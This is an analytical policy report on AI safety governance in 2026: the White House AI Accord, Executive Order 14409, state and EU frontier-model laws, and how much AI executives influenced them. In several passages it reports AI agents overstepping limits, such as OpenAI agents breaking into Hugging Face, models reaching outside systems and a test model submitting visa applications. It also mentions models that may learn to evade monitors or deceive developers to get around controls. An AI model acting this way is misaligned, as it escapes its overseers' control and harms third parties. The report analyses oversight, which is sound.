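Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing when the other country is also cutting off its computing power. Amodei needs an answer, since his plan would require China to accept both. The controls might give China a reason to negotiate, because Washington could offer to relax them in return for verifiable limits. But Amodei wants to keep the controls in place during the talks, which leaves China with less to gain.

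### Checking a joint slowdown

If the two governments agreed to a one-year ban on training models above a set level of capability, each would need to know where the other's large data centres were. Satellite pictures and electricity use can reveal most of them. Telling whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers is harder, and would take on-site inspectors or tamper-proof records from the chips. To find out whether researchers were using their best model to design a better one, each side would need something like embedded evaluators inside the other's companies. Neither government is likely to welcome them, since they would see the methods that each accuses the other of wanting to take or monopolise.

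The tracking required by the Chip Security Act could help, because arms inspectors as well as customs officers can use a record of where advanced chips are. But it would cover only American chips. The more successfully the other two bills keep those chips out of China, the more of China's AI will run on Huawei chips that Washington can't track.

The size of the lead determines how quickly inspectors must work. If the United States is eight months ahead and stops while China secretly continues, it will still be five months ahead if inspectors discover this after three months. If American companies cheated instead, China, which is already behind, would fall further behind from the first day, so it has reason to demand stricter inspections than the United States does.

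The effect on the American lead also depends on the form of the limit. If both countries slowed by the same proportion, the United States would stay ahead. But under a fixed ceiling on capability, like the thresholds OpenAI proposes, American companies would have to stop at the ceiling while Chinese developers caught up. The lead would disappear even if both countries complied.

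## What the engagement with governments has changed in policy

American policy on AI changed several times in 2026, often soon after executives had warned officials about their own products. The timing is weak evidence that the warnings influenced policy, because the agent break-ins, growing public alarm and a national election all occurred in the same months. Any of these could have moved politicians without the warnings from Amodei or Altman.

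### When the executives deserve credit

It is fair to credit the executives with a policy if at least one of them asked for it before officials proposed it, the text does what they asked, officials cite their arguments, and no other cause explains it better. Suppose an executive asks for compulsory audits in May, and in October a government invites companies to hire auditors. The request came first, but the policy doesn't do what the executive asked because it leaves the audits optional.

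The last condition is the hardest to judge because the causes overlap. Amodei wrote his September essay partly in response to the Hugging Face attack, so an official persuaded by the essay was also reacting to the attack. The test also misses influence that leaves no public trace, such as a phone call that keeps a clause out of a bill, so it is better at identifying undeserved credit than at measuring the companies' power.

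Public opinion is a serious rival explanation for the changes in policy. In a University of Massachusetts poll that IBTimes UK reported in November, 23 per cent of Americans said Trump had handled AI well and 57 per cent said poorly. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. A politician facing re-election would feel the pressure whether voters feared AI or objected to the data centres.

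A policy's legal force matters as much as its origin. A company can break a voluntary commitment without breaking the law. A legislature can make the commitment legally binding, but this may change little until an authority is willing to enforce it.

### What the six companies signed

The Accord is the most obvious candidate for credit because five of its six corporate signatories lead frontier developers. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino lists Brockman as OpenAI's signatory, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names Altman. Several other executives attended the White House meeting without signing, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only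 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's absence leaves a gap in the Accord's coverage because the company also trains large models.

The commitments fill one page, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that the models don't hack into systems.
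- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord has no common auditor and no standard method of testing. The Accord also doesn't define a level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to show the report to the government or the public. Trump called the Accord "almost like a constitution", but citizens can't ask a court to enforce it as they can with a constitution.

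Much of what the executives had requested is missing or much weaker.

| Request | What the Accord provides |
|---|---|
| Amodei: evaluators with access close to an employee's, free to publish | An outside auditor or evaluator who reports to a board committee |
| Amodei: common standards and limits among companies | Regular meetings about standards, but no limits |
| Hassabis: one standards body to test every developer's frontier models | Each company arranges its own assessment |
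| Altman: faster reporting of incidents | No duty to report incidents outside the company |
| Amodei: a law under which the government could block a model | A statement that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law |

The Accord therefore meets the first condition and mostly fails the second. Amodei proposed outside evaluators 17 days before the signing, and the Accord includes outside assessment. But its opening principle, that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, is much closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's. Trump also already preferred that principle, so he didn't need an executive to suggest it.

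The companies' incidents explain the clause about hacking better than any essay does. Mascellino connects the clause to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Trump also signed the accord five weeks before the midterms, about two weeks after calling fears of AI a hoax, and the election gave him a reason to appear to be taking action. The executives still deserve some credit, because a voluntary accord required their signatures. In exchange, the president endorsed controls that several of their companies already had.

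Even the promise to meet about standards carries legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Amodei had said companies might need an exemption for such cooperation, but the Accord could not give them one because a president cannot waive antitrust law by signing a pledge.

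### The December deadlines

The Accord got its first timetable on 3 December, when members of Trump's task force met representatives of the six signatories. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls into effect. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. About their boards, they promised only that they "will aim" to have an independent committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement that CNA reported.

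The dates make the promises easier to check, because an outsider can ask on 1 January whether xAI has hired an auditor. But a company could meet every deadline and still achieve very little. If it hired an auditor on 31 December and its board committee met on 31 January, the auditor would have had one month to examine the company, and the minimum standards might have come into force only on the day of the meeting.

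The auditors' job will also be difficult. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at a research institute that wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. An auditor can check that a monitoring system is switched on and that staff respond to its alerts, but it is much harder to find out whether a model has learned to avoid the monitor.

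Independent directors may not be independent enough to resist pressure from a president or a controlling shareholder. Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring Huang back, but it reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, as Lau and colleagues report. If the president can help change a board's decision about who runs the company, a committee of the same board may struggle to resist him over a delayed model. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who disagree with him.

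Anthropic has publicly come closest to the Accord's outside assessment by giving METR's staff access to its internal systems. It had promised that access before the Accord was signed, so the Accord didn't cause it. OpenAI made the same promise in September and has added its own safety monitoring. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have shown less that can be tied to the Accord, and their first deadline is still weeks away. The best evidence that the Accord had an effect would be a company hiring an auditor for the first time.

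### What happened to the promises of 2023

The Biden White House secured similar promises in 2023. In July, seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. All of the Accord's six corporate signatories except xAI took part.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording. For example, the commitment on research into societal risks became four questions, including whether the company advances safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised,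 and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 per cent, or four. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50 per cent. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models, so the commitment barely applied to them.

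These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company that protected its weights well but kept its methods secret would score zero, even though such secrecy can be sensible. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep most of its promises and still score badly.

The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. For example, OpenAI hired outside experts to try to make GPT-4 misbehave before releasing the model in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would run such tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

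They also recommend writing precise commitments and directing each one at the companies it fits. By these standards, the Accord is only a modest improvement. It covers fewer companies, most of which train frontier models, and it now has dates. But "robust" controls could mean almost anything, and the public still has no right to see whether they work. If each company published a short auditor's statement in July 2027 listing the controls examined and the faults found, outsiders could judge the Accord on better evidence than Wang and colleagues had.

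### Testing before release

Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Seventeen months later, and four months before the Accord, he signed a voluntary replacement that lets the government examine some models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

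The replacement, Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2 June 2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure whom the developer and the government choose together.

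Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to selected banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public in April. Under the order, it could give the government access as early as 30 January, allow only one day of access, or refuse. The order explicitly rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licensing or approval. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave expert help with pathogens would not be covered.

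An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. The cut to 30 days benefits developers, who lose sales while they wait, but that alone doesn't show that they asked for it.

There is little evidence that the executives shaped the order. Altman had asked for licences in 2023, and the order forbids them. Amodei published his plan for aircraft-style testing after Trump had signed the order. The order may even have influenced Hassabis, whose July proposal, like the order, has developers submit their models up to 30 days before release.

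Crowell & Moring thinks Trump was reacting to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Anthropic had made those risks obvious by withholding Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. If that is why the White House acted, Anthropic influenced policy more by showing what its model could do than any executive did by asking for a law.

The order has practical uses even though it doesn't compel developers to take part. It directed the Treasury and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. That could protect a rural hospital from an attack by any model, even one its developer never submitted for testing. But the clearinghouse addresses only the damage an agent could do, not whether anyone can control the agent.

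### A new name and a task force

Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence", signed on the same day as the Accord, doesn't change existing regulations or contracts, but it calls for draft legislation by 28 November to define the new term. None of the executives' published proposals had included the change. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 53 per cent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

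If one federal statute used "super intelligence" for ordinary AI and the Sanders–Casar bill used "superintelligence" for systems that surpass humans, a reader could mistake a ban on such systems for a ban on ordinary AI.

The Super Intelligence Force, the task force under Clayton, has more practical importance. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which did not discuss new laws or rules. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the group's 120 days from that date, so they would end on 12 February 2027. Under the charter, risk is still to be managed mainly through industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, and the White House can extend the group's work or hand it to an agency.

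Three committees divide the work, with Michael leading on reporting and response, Kupor on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson on law enforcement and responsibility. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton shares a working group on the Accord with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and that Sacks will lead a study of the risks. Sacks has spent more than a year accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering, so sceptics would find it hard to dismiss him if he concluded that the danger was serious. A reassuring report from him would persuade few people who didn't already agree.

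Clayton has borrowed the comparison with aviation that Amodei used in June, saying the government promoted flying and safety at the same time. Amodei wants a regulator to have a power over AI like the power to ground an aircraft. But Clayton rejects a pause and told CNBC that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports.

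Of the task force's work, incident reporting comes closest to something an executive requested. Altman asked the UN for faster reports on 23 September, and three weeks later Michael took charge of a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that he described progress on national reporting standards at the 12 November meeting. The administration has not announced that reporting will be compulsory.

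The officials' explanation counts against giving Altman the credit. They told companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Stan describes their first case as an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Companies had often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them. Learning about incidents from outsiders gave officials reason enough to want a warning system.

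The November meeting also considered how to protect banks, energy companies and emergency services that report attacks. Customers might sue a bank that admits a weakness, which gives banks a reason to stay quiet. A 2015 law gives companies some legal protection when they share information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in December. If it lapses, companies will face more legal risk for sharing the information the task force asks them for.

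### What Congress has passed

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a frontier safety law and had come no closer than committee approval. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills between the start of the summer and 17 September, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, but that none had reached the House floor. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled by the end of September. The executives have therefore not obtained the binding federal rules that Amodei and, more recently, OpenAI have asked for.

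Democrats are preparing to try again in January. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make developers liable for harm an AI system causes by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. Under that rule, Hugging Face could sue over a break-in by an agent much as it could sue a human hacker. House Democratic committee leaders have also asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

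Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate serious incidents as they happen. But with 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto by Trump, assuming every member voted and all Democrats supported the override.

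If a law passes in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the executives contributed to it. Cantwell's proposals resemble Amodei's testing plan, but her party also won control of the committees in the election and had a reason to act because of the incidents.

### Duties already in force

The states and the European Union have gone further than Congress. Three laws set the main legal limits on frontier developers.

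| Law | Main duties | Who must comply | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish safety plans and reports on new models; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety plans; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Developers above the same two thresholds | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
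| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, generally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

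Illinois's SB 315 adds independent safety audits to transparency requirements like those in California and New York. In October 2026, California passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with the people and organisations that assess AI. Crowell & Moring describes the result as a process for validating auditors. This should make it harder for developers to use unqualified auditors, but it doesn't by itself require them to hire an auditor.

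The fines vary widely in size. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion in July, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The largest New York fine would cost it less than half an hour's revenue. An EU fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be nearly $2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. California can fine a company for each violation, so the fines for a long series of violations would add up, but publicity and possible lawsuits are probably the bigger deterrent there.

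EU regulators also have powers over frontier models that no American regulator has. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. These powers are close to what Amodei wants for an American agency, but they apply once a model is on the market and don't let the Commission stop a company from training one in the United States.

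The reporting rule in California's SB 53 has an important gap. The law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but the July attack on Hugging Face physically hurt nobody. The attack would probably have been reportable only if it counted as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That part of the definition excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, so OpenAI could have disputed that the attack qualified. Even if it did qualify, the 15 days to report it would have started on 19 July, when OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, rather than on 11 July, when they broke in.

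SB 53 is the executives' clearest success, though they achieved it partly by example. The law mainly requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic had introduced such a policy voluntarily in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by the following May, so legislators knew that companies could meet the requirement. Anthropic also endorsed the bill before the final vote. But the companies influenced what California required more than whether it acted. Wiener had started with the stronger SB 1047, and he wrote SB 53 after an expert group appointed by Newsom had recommended more transparency.

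In New York, the lighter final penalties match one company's complaints better than the original bill matches any executive's request. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law, which is some evidence of influence but doesn't show that they asked for it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction too late to have prompted the European rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and EU governments had agreed on rules for general-purpose AI by the end of 2022, months before the statement.

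### Who is enforcing anything

Most enforcement so far has come from authorities that the executives had not asked to act. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its agents' intrusions. Crowell & Moring says private plaintiffs, congressional committees, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission are also pursuing AI developers more aggressively. The companies' incidents explain these actions far better than their appeals for oversight do.

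Clayton says the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing by AI companies, and this could give the Accord some force even though it is voluntary. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it has often punished companies for breaking promises in their privacy policies. If Meta advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had examined them, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. It would have a much weaker case against a company that hired an auditor, ignored the findings and said nothing in public. Ferguson, who would help decide whether to bring such a case, leads both the FTC and the task force's committee on law enforcement.

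The European Commission's new powers will be a better test of whether law restrains frontier developers, because the Commission doesn't depend on the White House. But it still has to consider how the White House would react, since a large fine on an American developer could lead to a trade dispute.

### The United Nations and the British proposal

Altman and Amodei both briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, but no resolution limiting AI appears to have followed. The Council can impose duties on states only through a resolution, which needs nine of 15 votes and can be vetoed by any permanent member, including the United States and China. A binding limit has little chance there, because Trump told the UN just before the briefing that he would encourage superintelligence, and China rejects Amodei's version of cooperation.

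Two days after Altman asked in a speech for secure channels through which governments could share warnings, Washington and Beijing announced a channel for AI incidents. The speech is very unlikely to have been the cause, because Bessent and He had already discussed rogue agents during trade talks earlier that month, and governments rarely arrange such a channel in two days. The speech may have made the announcement more welcome.

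The UN's main AI institutions, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, also predate the briefing. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. They could develop the evidence and shared vocabulary that Altman's international standards would need, but they can't require companies to meet those standards.

Hassabis has backed Britain's proposal for a global pact, but governments have not signed one. If they did, he would deserve credit only as a supporter, unless the text included something he had asked for first, such as certification that depends on a system's capabilities, which would be easy to recognise as his idea. He would have contributed little to a pact that committed governments only to cooperate on AI safety, and developers could continue as before.
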